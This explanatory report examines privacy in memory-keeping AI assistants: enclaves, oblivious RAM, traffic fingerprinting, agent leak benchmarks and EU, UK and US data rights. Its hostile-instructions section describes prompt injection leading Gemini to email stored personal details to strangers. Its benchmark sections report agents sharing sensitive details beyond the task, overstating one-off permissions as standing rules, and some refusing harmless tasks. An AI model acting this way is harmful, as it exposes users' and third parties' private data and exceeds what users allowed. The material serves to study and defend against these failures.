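Muse has two machines with easily confused names. Users have had the Secure VM since the launch. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how it keeps the agent in one isolated area and passwords in another, so the agent can use a password without seeing it. Other users' agents can't reach the machine. These barriers protect Nora from other users and from her own agent's mistakes, but they don't keep out Meta, which runs the underlying servers. Muse also sends limited data out of the machine for the model to process and for telemetry (information about how the software is running).

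Meta also had to urgently repair the barriers between users. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. In a VM escape, a program gets out of its simulated computer and into the systems around it.

The Confidential VM is supposed to shut out Meta as well. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promised to encrypt the whole machine "later this year" with a key that only the user holds. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also gives the end of the year as Meta's target. The option was not yet available when Fried wrote about it in late September, and there was no report of a release by early October. Unless Meta clearly shows otherwise, it is safest to assume that an inbox connected to Muse goes into the standard machine.

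The promise also has to cover the server that runs the model. If the Confidential VM sent Nora's emails to an ordinary server for processing, as the Secure VM may do now, Meta could read them there. The key is another difficulty. Muse keeps working after people close the app, so the Confidential VM would presumably have to hold the key in its own memory while Nora's phone was off. If she lost every copy of the key, Meta could not recover her record.

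### Encrypted storage can still leak

An enclave's memory is small and expensive, so a large record has to be stored on ordinary disks outside it. Encryption hides the contents of each piece, but the company can still see which pieces the enclave fetches.

Suppose a company stores Ines's record as 200,000 numbered blocks. On 3 March an email from a fertility clinic reaches her inbox, and a second later her assistant saves block 88,301. If the same company runs her email, it can guess what the block contains. When she asks a question in May and the enclave fetches that block and others saved on the days of her appointments, the company can work out the question's topic without decrypting anything. Kaviani and colleagues consider this pattern of fetches nearly as revealing as the text of the question, because the search retrieves memories that are similar in meaning to the question.

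One defence is to load the whole record for every question, so that all questions look the same from outside. The researchers built a comparison system that does this, and Google's team confirmed that it was a reasonable version of Google's design. With 524,000 entries, the system moved 4.5 gigabytes per question.

Opal moved about 12 megabytes. It uses oblivious RAM, which arranges the encrypted blocks in a branching tree. In the tests, the tree had 16,384 end points, and each block lies somewhere on the path from the top to one of them. To fetch a block, the enclave reads one block from every level of its path, about 15 in all, and keeps only the one it needs. It then assigns that block to a new random path. If Ines asks about the clinic twice, the company sees two random paths and can't tell that she wanted the same memory. Doubling the record adds only one level to the tree.

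The number of fetches could also reveal something about a question, since a difficult one might need more. Opal therefore always fetches 200 candidates and then ten passages of text. To make good use of this fixed number, it keeps its small graph of people, sources and times inside the enclave. If Ines asks what Marta said about the flat last Monday, the enclave uses the graph to rule out other people and days before it fetches anything.

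Opal answered a typical question in 2.27 seconds, a quarter of a second longer than the same system without this protection. Loading everything took 4.56 seconds. Opal saved a new memory in 0.48 seconds, compared with 6.53 for loading everything. The researchers estimate that serving a million users would cost $3.68 per user a year, including the models, compared with $34.03 for loading everything. These results come from generated data, but the added delay is small enough that a company could hardly use it to justify leaving the pattern exposed. A major AI provider, which the researchers don't name, is considering the method.

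Opal also removes most items after about a year to keep the tree small, though memories that the user keeps returning to can last longer. In a three-year test, removing older items lowered accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. That loss may be fine for an assistant that mostly needs recent emails, but someone who wanted a lifelog like Gordon Bell's would need a larger store.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

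Opal does not hide when Ines uses her assistant, or how long her messages and its answers are. Her internet provider or employer could see similar timing and sizes on the network. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an eavesdropper could learn from the size and timing of encrypted data. A web search produces one burst of data when the agent collects pages and another when it summarises them. Creating an image produces a short text and, after a wait, a large burst.

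The software AgentPrint learned these patterns from 50 specialised agents. It identified the kind of task an agent was doing 94.1% of the time and the specific agent 86.7% of the time. An eavesdropper could therefore learn, without reading any messages, that someone often uses an agent for diagnosing illnesses and so might be a doctor or might be ill.

The researchers then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted a guess as correct if the right group was among the top three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Guesses were correct 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and 58.9% of the time across all occupations. For 49 real people, guesses were correct 69.1% of the time, but this test relied on which agents they preferred, so it is weaker evidence about eavesdropping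 on real traffic.

A general assistant would reveal less, because everyone's traffic would go to the same service. A local model would keep most of the exchange off the network, though its web searches would still be visible. A cloud assistant could pad its messages to a standard size and add delays, but this would make it slower and use more data.

### Chip makers, code and auditors

Confidential computing reduces how much Nora has to trust Meta, but she then has to trust others, starting with the chip maker, because everything depends on its signature. Kaviani and colleagues ran Opal on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, and their security proof assumes that nobody can read an enclave's memory. They acknowledge research on attacks that extract data through timing, power use or physical access to the machine. Current chips make these attacks much harder, but physical access is still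 a concern here because the company Nora wants to keep out owns the building where the machine stands.

The code can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The security firm found them before launch, and Meta fixed them all. Some of the risk comes from whatever the fingerprint doesn't cover. For example, if an enclave read a settings file after the chip had computed the fingerprint, someone could use that file to change the program's behaviour, and the proof would still look correct. The hardware alone would not have protected users from these mistakes, which is a good argument for independent checks.

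Meta plans several checks for the Confidential VM, according to WIRED. Security firms will regularly audit the source code, and Meta will publish the finished program along with a log that lets users verify their connection. Outside experts could then notice if Meta ran an unlisted version. But Meta chooses the firms that see the source, and the published program will be machine instructions, which few people can read. Meta also supplies the app on Nora's phone that checks the proof. If that app skipped the check, she probably wouldn't notice.

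This is still a large improvement on a privacy policy. To read Nora's record secretly, Meta would have to exploit a flaw in the chip or get altered code past the log and the auditors, and both are riskier than querying a database.

### Would a pod still be useful?

If the Confidential VM works as Meta describes, it will protect Nora's record from the company that stores it better than an ordinary pod protects Ines's, because the pod's host can read the files. Someone who mainly worries about snooping may not need a pod.

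However, the key wouldn't help Nora leave Muse. Her record would sit on Meta's servers in whatever form Muse had saved it, and she couldn't give Gemini access unless Meta allowed it. She could download the record only if Meta built an export tool, and another assistant would have to be able to read the files. If Meta closed Muse or raised its prices, she would still have the key but might have no other software that could open the record. Meta would also still decide what the software does with her data.

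Pods are meant to solve these problems, and enclaves could keep a pod's host from reading the files in it. The host could run the pod's software in a confidential virtual machine that gets its key from Ines's phone. The software could still edit and convert her files.

Her pod could also require attestation before releasing the restaurant visits, so that they went only to an assistant whose code independent experts had checked and found to delete the data after answering. That would give her some of the control over copying that Solid's supporters say no technology can guarantee. But assistant makers would have to agree to run approved code, and ones as large as Google could refuse. The protection would also end when the assistant had to pass data to someone else to carry out a task. To book Ines's birthday dinner, it would have to give the restaurant her name, the date and the number of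 guests, and the restaurant would keep them on an ordinary computer.

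## Does an assistant with access share only what the task needs?

If Ines's assistant can read her sleep data when it books her birthday dinner, it might tell the restaurant that she has been sleeping badly and would like an early table. Neither her pod's access rules nor an enclave would prevent this, because sending messages is part of the assistant's job. What the restaurant learns depends mostly on how well the model filters out details that don't belong in the message.

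### Five parts of a message

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to judge whether sharing information is proper. It describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The flow is proper if all five fit the norms of the setting. Goel and Gurevych point out in *Capable but Careless* (2026) that marking each item as secret or not secret isn't enough, because the same item may be fine to share with family but wrong to share with a colleague.

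Suppose Ines sees a doctor about her sleep and lets her assistant read `/health/`. The assistant sends the doctor a summary: "Ines woke at 4 a.m. on 19 of the last 30 nights." The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the assistant also asks her manager to move it, giving the same sentence as the reason.

| | Message to the doctor | Message to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ines's assistant | Ines's assistant |
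| Recipient | Her doctor | Her manager |
| Subject | Ines | Ines |
| Type of information | Sleep record | Sleep record |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | None that cover her health, since the manager only needs a new time |

The pod would treat both cases as a permitted read of the same file. The second message is improper because of its recipient and terms. The assistant could fix it by sharing a different type of information, such as "Ines has an appointment at ten", which most managers would accept. The first message would also be improper if the assistant added that Marta sleeps badly too, because Marta told that to her sister, not to her sister's doctor.

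The assistant and the company that runs it also receive the user's data. *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, a 2026 study of what disabled people tell assistants, found that participants described detailed norms for the assistant but said much less about the company. Someone may therefore think carefully about whether to tell an assistant something without considering whether to tell the company.

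### Knowing the rule and following it

Early tests gave models short written situations. In ConfAIde (2023), GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025). PrivacyLens (2024) had models carry out tasks with tools. It showed a gap between the privacy norms models could state and how they behaved when following a user's instructions, according to *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026).

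*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a forum, a shopping site and a code-sharing site. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, email thread or notes that mixed useful information with sensitive details the task didn't need. In one task, the agent approved a colleague's code with a short comment, as asked, but also revealed another colleague's upcoming absence. Without special privacy instructions, agents leaked some of these details in 10% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46% with GPT-4o mini.

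The researchers also asked most of the models directly whether each detail was acceptable to share, and concluded that direct questions make models look more careful than they are. The evidence is mixed. Their comparison table repeats the task-completion scores where the privacy scores should be. With the privacy scores from their main results substituted, GPT-4o mini did much better when asked (89%) than when doing the task (54%), but two Llama models did somewhat better when doing the task.

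Long messages were the main problem. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A prompt with privacy rules and worked examples reduced the number of forum-post tasks with leaks from 89 to 18. The agents also completed slightly fewer tasks with this prompt, mostly because they refused harmless ones.

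### Small risks over many messages

An assistant with memory writes many messages for the same person, so even a small risk in each can add up. If each email independently has a 2% chance of revealing a particular detail to the wrong person, the chance that at least one of 50 emails does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

*CIMemories* measures how leaks build up as a model does more tasks. Mireshghallah and colleagues created ten imaginary people with an average of 147 personal details each, and gave models all of a person's details along with tasks such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. They then calculated the share of details that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have. For GPT-5, this share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. The share reached 25.1% when GPT-5 did each task five times, because it leaked different details each time.

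Models that leaked less tended to leave out more of what the task required. GPT-4o had the lowest leak score, 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary details. Qwen-3 32B included 58%, but its leak score was 69%. Models were better at choosing the right topic than the right details within it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial details the office needed but also 14% of those it didn't.

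GPT-5 also labelled which details were appropriate to share, in the roles of people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. The researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. This removed most debatable cases, but GPT-5 still set the standard for its own test.

### Newer models with more tools

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores. The researchers built 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and a calendar, and checked that each task could be done without revealing anything protected. In one example, a recruiter asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent finds a sensitive background check and includes it in the update.

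| Model and agent software | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79% | 96% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94% | 98% |

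All the models completed at least 95% of the tasks, so those that leaked less did not do so by leaving more tasks unfinished. The software around the model also affects how often it leaks data. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked data was 11 percentage points higher with OpenClaw than with Claude Code.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often an assistant would leak in everyday use, because the researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only those that had already made another model leak. The scores are more useful for comparing assistants. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, found violation rates of 16% to 51% in simulated office work, so the problem isn't limited to one set of tasks.

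The agents were best at protecting obviously sensitive data. On average, they leaked 17% of the credit card details and 29% of the US social security numbers they should have protected, but 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. A lifelog consists largely of bookings and preferences, which can also be sensitive, as Nora's hotel booking shows.

### What counts as a leak

Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, and 12 of the agents leaked in more than half. Some of these leaks are open to dispute. In one, a user asks Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send a colleague a status update with "the remaining". The agent sends all 12 items, including reminders about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. The researchers count this as a serious leak. Most people would have left out the vet, but the agent roughly followed the user's literal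 request.

Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 judgements from 599 people on pairs of messages that agents had written. Two people who read the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked something. An assistant that followed the majority would therefore sometimes share more, or less, than its user wanted.

In their test, GPT-5.5 leaked in 23% of cases, and in 15% when it was instructed to protect privacy. The same instruction reduced leaks by Claude Opus 4.7 from 34% to 23%, but increased the share of cases in which it left out needed information from 11% to 17%. The researchers had again selected situations in which models leaked.

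Small models did much worse, with Qwen3-8B leaking in 75% of cases. This matters to anyone who runs an assistant at home for privacy, because a local model keeps Ines's record away from a cloud company but may be more likely to tell her manager about her sleep. Training can help. The researchers used people's judgements to train a model with four billion parameters, which cut its leaks from 56% to 29%, but still only a third of its messages included everything necessary and nothing inappropriate. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful may have the opposite effect, causing it to volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

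### Hostile instructions

Besides sharing data carelessly, an assistant may disclose it on a stranger's instructions. Assistants read emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote, and these can contain instructions meant for the assistant. The model receives them in much the same form as its user's request, so it may follow them.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, documented such a disclosure in a product that people use. They set up accounts for invented people, told the assistants about them, and tested what the assistants would reveal. Outside text crafted for the purpose led Gemini to put stored details into emails to a third party in 31.9% of attempts. Over the whole test, Gemini revealed 59 of 83 kinds of detail at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. It mostly protected identifiers such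 as official numbers. They tried this only with Gemini because the other four assistants did not send emails by themselves during the experiments. This controlled test doesn't measure how often criminals succeed.

Text can also affect what an assistant remembers, even when nobody means any harm. If a pasted email tells its original reader to remember something, the assistant may treat that as a request from its user. In the same audit, such wording raised the share of personal details that Copilot stored from 40% to 65%.

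One defence is to split the assistant into a part that reads the stranger's email and a part that can send messages. The reading part can't send anything, and may pass on only a simple value such as a date or a price. The sending part never sees the email, so a hostile instruction in it can't reach that part directly. This also makes the assistant less useful. If Ines asked it to "do whatever the plumber's email says", the sending part couldn't read what the plumber wanted.

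A weaker version, tested by Goel and Gurevych, has a second model remove inappropriate details from each message before it is sent. Across three agents, leaks fell from 38% to 10%, but the share of messages that contained everything necessary also fell sharply, from 63% to 23%. The second model had no information about the task, so it often deleted details that the recipient needed. The test included no hostile text, so this check might do worse against a real attack.

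Better instructions reduced careless leaks with far fewer drawbacks. When the agents had to name the recipient and what was appropriate to share with that person before writing, they leaked information in 16% of the tasks they attempted, down from 52%, and the share of complete messages rose from 63% to 86%. Such instructions are probably less reliable against an attacker, because they depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

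Another approach is to limit the data the assistant receives. Tamber and colleagues describe AirGapAgent, a 2024 design that filters a user's data before passing it to the assistant. An assistant that had received only a date and a number of guests could not reveal Ines's sleep record, whatever instructions a stranger emailed. Choosing the right data is difficult, however. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested a similar filter using GPT-4o and found the results unsatisfactory.

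### Asking for permission

An assistant could ask its user before it reads or sends anything sensitive. This leaves the decision to the person who knows the norms best, provided they read the question. None of these tests measured how often people approve requests without reading them, so they don't show how much protection the prompts give.

Suppose Ines's assistant asks for permission 60 times a day and one request in 200 is a mistake, or about two mistakes a week. If she reads only one request in ten properly, she will catch about one mistake every five weeks and approve the other nine or ten made in that time. If the assistant asked only three times a day, about unusual messages, she could read every request. Fewer prompts would then protect her better, as long as the software chose the right ones to show.

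Narrower permissions could also help. The permission Ines gave for restaurant suggestions covers only her dining folder and ends on 31 December, but it doesn't limit what the assistant sends. A permission for a single task could also limit that, by letting the assistant send one restaurant the booking details and nothing else. Ines would approve the task once, and the software would block a message about her sleep without asking her. She should then face fewer questions and answer them better, though this prediction is based only on the design and needs a trial with real users. Single-task permissions also suit a dinner booking better than an open request such as "deal with my inbox".

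The software that enforces these limits should be separate from the model, because models can keep an inaccurate record of what a user allowed. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested agents that write notes for themselves after working with a user. When Claude models recorded a permission, 69% to 94% of their notes stated it as a standing rule, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6. If Ines let her assistant email her manager once, it might later treat that as permission to do so at any time. In one comparison, GPT-5.6's notes from a session in which the user had told it to "prioritize speed here" raised its rate of unsafe actions from 18% to 30%. A full transcript of the same session had little effect, so the agent probably lost some of the context when it shortened the session to a note.

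Software that learns from people's past choices could make this worse. Maeda and colleagues, whose system Puda leaves the choice to the user, warn that relying on learned privacy preferences can reinforce poor decisions. If Ines approved 50 requests without reading them because she was tired, the software might treat those approvals as evidence that she didn't mind sharing her data.

When a permission expires, the assistant's memory isn't cleared, and deleting that memory doesn't always work. Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could from each account and then asked about the invented people again. In one version of the test, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 27% of its answers to direct questions, while Gemini never did and Claude almost never did.

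### Does a pod limit the damage?

A pod can help because its server, rather than the model, enforces the access rules. If the assistant's notes list a permanent permission to read `/health/` but that permission has ended, the server will still refuse the request. A hostile email can't change that either, unless the assistant can edit the rules.

Some evidence suggests that assistants leak less personal information when they have less to read. In *CIMemories*, models leaked more as their memories held more about a person. Goel and Gurevych found that agents leaked about as much when given a text version of the screen as when given both the text and a picture. They concluded that the main difficulty was the amount of mixed personal content the agents had to sort through. Limiting an assistant to what it needs for one task would reduce that amount.

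But a pod can also make it easier to give too much access. One permission for the top folder could cover Ines's bank records, sleep data, messages and dinners, and any files she adds later. A single hostile email could then put all of them at risk. Gemini users who choose "Connect all" face a similar danger, so the problem is the breadth of the permission more than the pod itself. Still, Ines would have to connect separate services one by one, whereas in a pod the broadest permission may be the quickest to give.

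Ines could give the assistant a separate identity for each kind of task, so that the one that writes to her manager couldn't access `/health/`. This might not be enough, because some files mix several parts of her life. Guo and colleagues found that agents were more likely to leak protected information from calendars than from any other application. To move the meeting, Ines's assistant has to read her calendar, where the entry for ten o'clock might say "sleep clinic". Solid's permissions can't hide just the title, but a trusted app could keep a second calendar in the pod that shows only the times she is busy, so the assistant could move the meeting without learning why she is busy.

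## What rights does the law give people over the record?

EU law may require an assistant's maker to delete its copies of Ines's restaurant visits, which her pod can't do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, puts duties on every "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. People can send a controller requests about their data, usually for free. The controller has a month to respond, or up to three months if a request is complex.

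### Access, erasure and portability

The right of access lets Ines get a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and find out what the company uses it for and who receives it. Personal data includes opinions and conclusions. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data. People don't need to justify a request. In 2023 the court ruled that a patient could get a free first copy of his records from his dentist, even though he wanted it for a possible claim against the dentist.

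The right to erasure is narrower. Ines can use it if, for example, she withdraws the consent a company relied on and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The company must then delete the data and notify anyone it passed the data to, unless notifying them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. So the assistant's maker might have to delete its record of her visits and notify the company that runs the model. But her bank can refuse to delete the payment to Baan Thai, because other laws require banks to keep payment records for years.

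The right to data portability requires a company to give people their data in a structured, commonly used format that software can read. People can also have the data sent directly to another company where this is technically feasible. The right applies only if the company processes the data based on their consent or a contract with them, and it covers only data they "provided".

European regulators interpret "provided" generously. In guidance from 2017, they included data that a service records while someone uses it, such as a search history or the heartbeat measured by a watch. They excluded what the company then works out for itself, such as a credit score. Applied to an assistant's records about Ines, the line falls roughly here:

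| Entry | Where it came from | Portable? |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't eat meat" | Ines typed it | Yes |
| 1,600 steps on 14 March | Her watch measured them | Yes |
| "Likes Thai food" | The assistant inferred it from her visits | Generally not |
| "Probably has depression" | The assistant inferred it from four weak signals | Generally not |

A company can fairly object to giving rivals the results of its own analysis, but those results are much of the value of an assistant that someone has used for two years. If Ines switched to another assistant, she could take her chats with her, but the new assistant would have to redo the analysis. Limits like this are one reason Fenwick and colleagues want people to hold their data themselves.

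The right of access does cover inferences, which narrows the gap in practice. Ines could ask for a copy of them and paste it into another assistant. But the company could send that copy as a PDF, and wouldn't have to transfer it directly to a competitor.

She can also have false entries corrected. The entry about depression gets extra protection as health data, even though she never told anyone she was depressed. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact counts as sensitive. A company needs her explicit consent, or one of a short list of other grounds, to use the entry.

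### Rules for the largest platforms

The Digital Markets Act adds duties for companies the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The duties apply to particular services, such as Google Search, Maps and YouTube.

A gatekeeper needs a person's consent before it combines their data from one of these services with data from its other services. If they refuse, it can't ask again for the same purpose within a year. Search is one of these services, so Google would need consent that meets the GDPR's standard to combine Ines's searches with her Gmail. This rule is relevant to Google's October exception for ads. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between letting it combine their data for personalised ads and paying for a subscription.

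The Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers to offer continuous, real-time portability. Ines can authorise another company to keep receiving her data, free of charge, whereas under the GDPR she may wait a month for a file that is out of date by the time it arrives. In 2024, Google built an interface that lets people grant this continuing access for 30 or 180 days, or allow a single transfer.

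But the duty doesn't cover Gmail or Google Photos, two of the sources that would be most useful to an assistant. In 2023 the Commission accepted Google's argument that Gmail should stay off the list despite its size, and Google Photos wasn't on it either. Ines therefore has to rely mainly on the slower GDPR rights for her email and photos. The first list also contained no virtual assistants, although the act has a category for them.

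### Watches and medical records

The Data Act has applied since September 2025 to connected products such as watches, cars and fridges. Ines can ask for the data her use of the watch generates and have it sent to a company she chooses, continuously if that is feasible. The act covers raw readings and data that software has cleaned up, but not conclusions drawn from them. Her step counts are probably included, but a "recovery score" that the maker calculates with its own formula may not be. Makers must also build easy access to the data into products that go on sale after 12 September 2026.

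The Data Act excludes gatekeepers as recipients. Ines could have the watch's maker send her sleep data to a pod or a small company's assistant, but she couldn't use the act to have it sent to Gemini or Muse. She could still try the GDPR, which has no such exclusion. Lawmakers wanted to avoid giving the largest platforms more data, but the exclusion also limits people who prefer those platforms' assistants.

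Makers can already refuse to share trade secrets in exceptional cases, if they show that serious economic damage is highly likely. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June 2026 draft of the member states' position, would also let them refuse when there is a high risk that the secrets would end up with entities in countries where legal protection is weak or unenforced. In comments to the Council, the Czech government objected that the wording would make the exemptions widely applicable and undermine the act's main principles.

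Medical records have their own law, the European Health Data Space, which took effect in March 2025 but applies in stages. From March 2029, people should have immediate electronic access to patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 2031 to scans, test results and discharge reports. They will also be able to restrict which health professionals see their records. Until then, Ines has to rely on the GDPR and whatever Belgium's health portals offer.

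### Proposed changes to the GDPR

These laws may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the Data Act and other laws. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports should happen in February. The current GDPR applies in the meantime.

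The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data that could identify someone would not always count as personal. The member states rejected this. Under a narrower definition, a model company that received one of Charlie's disguised prompts might have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it. In the June draft, the Council of the EU said that impersonal data can become personal once it reaches someone with the means to identify the person, and that this affects the sender as well as the recipient. If Charlie sent prompts through Ines's own account, the model company would clearly have those means.

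The proposal on access requests matters more to anyone who wants to build a lifelog. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Commission would let controllers refuse or charge for a request if the person was abusing their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Ines might want her records to search them or give them to an assistant. Neither purpose is obviously data protection, so a company that didn't want to lose her could call the request abusive. The EU's data protection authorities replied that the test should be whether the person had an abusive intention. They also questioned whether the restriction was needed at all, according to noyb's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary by an Austrian privacy group.

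Parliament may side with them. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft from two parliamentary committees that largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights.

The member states would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl writes that companies could do so without first replacing names with codes, if they had a "legitimate interest" and let people object. The June draft was stricter about sensitive data, allowing an exception only for details that ended up in training data incidentally, and not for those that people give an AI system while using it. The exception would probably not cover a medical letter that an assistant read in someone's inbox.

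### The Irish commitments on private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead in supervising many large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. They committed not to after what the DPC calls extensive engagement. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion and a breach of the GDPR, and says it will take further action if necessary.

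The statement doesn't name the companies, so it's unclear whether the plans included Google's practice of training on summaries and excerpts from Gmail. But the regulator's wording covers data "extracted" from messages, which seems to include Google's summaries. Ines should benefit from the commitments, but Nora has no claim to them because she is in Chicago.

A ban on training should also benefit people who never use an assistant. The Data Protection Commission points out that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know about the agent. If Marta emails her sister Ines about her own sleep, opting out in Marta's account doesn't protect the email, because Ines's assistant reads it in Ines's inbox. A ban protects both sisters without either having to find a setting.

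The commitments cover only training, so an assistant can still read Marta's email to answer Ines's questions, and may save what it finds. The regulator secured commitments from several companies not to train on health data, but is still discussing this and other issues with them.

### Muse in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rights after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets ministers create schemes that require companies in a particular industry to share a customer's data with authorised firms when the customer asks.

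Meta launched Muse in the UK in November 2026. On 24 November, the ICO, the British data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had made Meta's legal duties clear to the company before the launch. In particular, users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public could include someone like Marta, whose details are in another person's inbox. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so that the regulator can examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops.

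Voluntary monitoring lets the ICO examine a fast-changing product earlier than an investigation after a complaint would. But it is unclear from the statement what Meta will report, how often, or whether the public will see any of it. The ICO can still fine Meta up to 4% of worldwide turnover, because its legal powers don't depend on the scheme. TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’* reports that the competition regulator has also been working with Meta on the launch.

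The British regulator, the ICO, expects the makers of consumer agents to build privacy in from the start. In an earlier report on agents, it said that organisations remain responsible for the systems they develop, deploy or integrate. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, an ICO official: "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". A maker is therefore still responsible if its agent sends Ines's sleep record to her manager without being told to.

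Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises what companies should tell people: who supplies the agent, how and why it uses their data, and what rights they have. Companies should work this out before the agent starts processing data, and assess the risks where appropriate. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising, includes sections on user choice, profiling and inferences, and covers agents that shop for people.

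These duties are hard to carry out when an agent passes data through many tools. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) describes the regulator's concern that companies may struggle to find or change one person's data, and that a false statement could spread to other databases and agents. If Ines had the film removed from "dinner with sister", a shopping agent that had already received "likes horror films with her sister" might keep that inference. To pass on the correction, the assistant's maker would need a log of everything the assistant had sent.

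The detailed rules are still to come. The UK regulator, the ICO, asked companies about six themes, including security, logging and who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It will use the answers to develop a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

### American state law

Privacy rights in the United States depend heavily on where someone lives, and California's are among the strongest. Residents can ask a large company for the specific personal information it holds about them, which the state defines to include inferences the company uses to build a profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose even inferences they generated themselves. A Californian could therefore ask Google for its "personal insights", much as Ines can under the right of access.

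California's Delete Act also lets people use a state website to ask every registered data broker to delete their data with one request. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The act doesn't cover data that a company collected directly from its own customers, so a request wouldn't clear an assistant's memory.

Other states give people less. Like EU portability, Virginia's right to a copy covers only data that the person provided, so it excludes the assistant's conclusions. Utah passed a more ambitious law in 2025, the Digital Choice Act, with a start date of 1 July 2026. It requires social media companies to let people move their data, including their connections to other users, to competing services through open interfaces. The Utah law is closer to the continuous portability in the Digital Markets Act, but it covers social networks, not assistants.

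Illinois, where Nora lives, had no general consumer privacy law at the start of 2026, but it has a strict biometric data law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. In 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle a case about how Google Photos groups pictures by face. Nora has much weaker rights over the email about her hotel in Rochester than over scans of her face. For the email, she depends mostly on the export and deletion tools that Google chooses to offer.

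### Who is responsible for a pod?

With an ordinary service, one company usually makes the decisions. With a pod, Ines decides who gets access, the host decides how to store and protect the files, and the assistant's maker decides what to do with its copy. The GDPR treats each decision separately. Whoever decides the purpose and essential means of the processing is the controller. A company that only follows a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. Two parties that decide together are joint controllers.

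People who use data for purely personal or household activities don't have to follow the GDPR. When Ines keeps a photo of Marta in her pod and searches it for herself, she doesn't need Marta's consent under the GDPR, and Marta can't use the GDPR to make her delete the photo. Courts have interpreted this exemption narrowly. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish woman who had written about her fellow parish volunteers on a public web page. In 2014 it refused it to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. By the same reasoning, a lifelogger who records strangers with a camera all day might fall outside the exemption.

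Applied to Ines's pod, these rules would probably work as follows, though a regulator or court could see some cases differently:

| What happens | Who decides | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ines stores the photo of Marta for herself | Ines | Ines is exempt, but the host still has to protect the file |
| An assistant reads her restaurant visits to answer her question | Ines sets the task, and the maker decides how to store and use the data | The maker, as controller |
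| Another company runs the model on the maker's instructions | The maker | The maker, with the other company as its processor |
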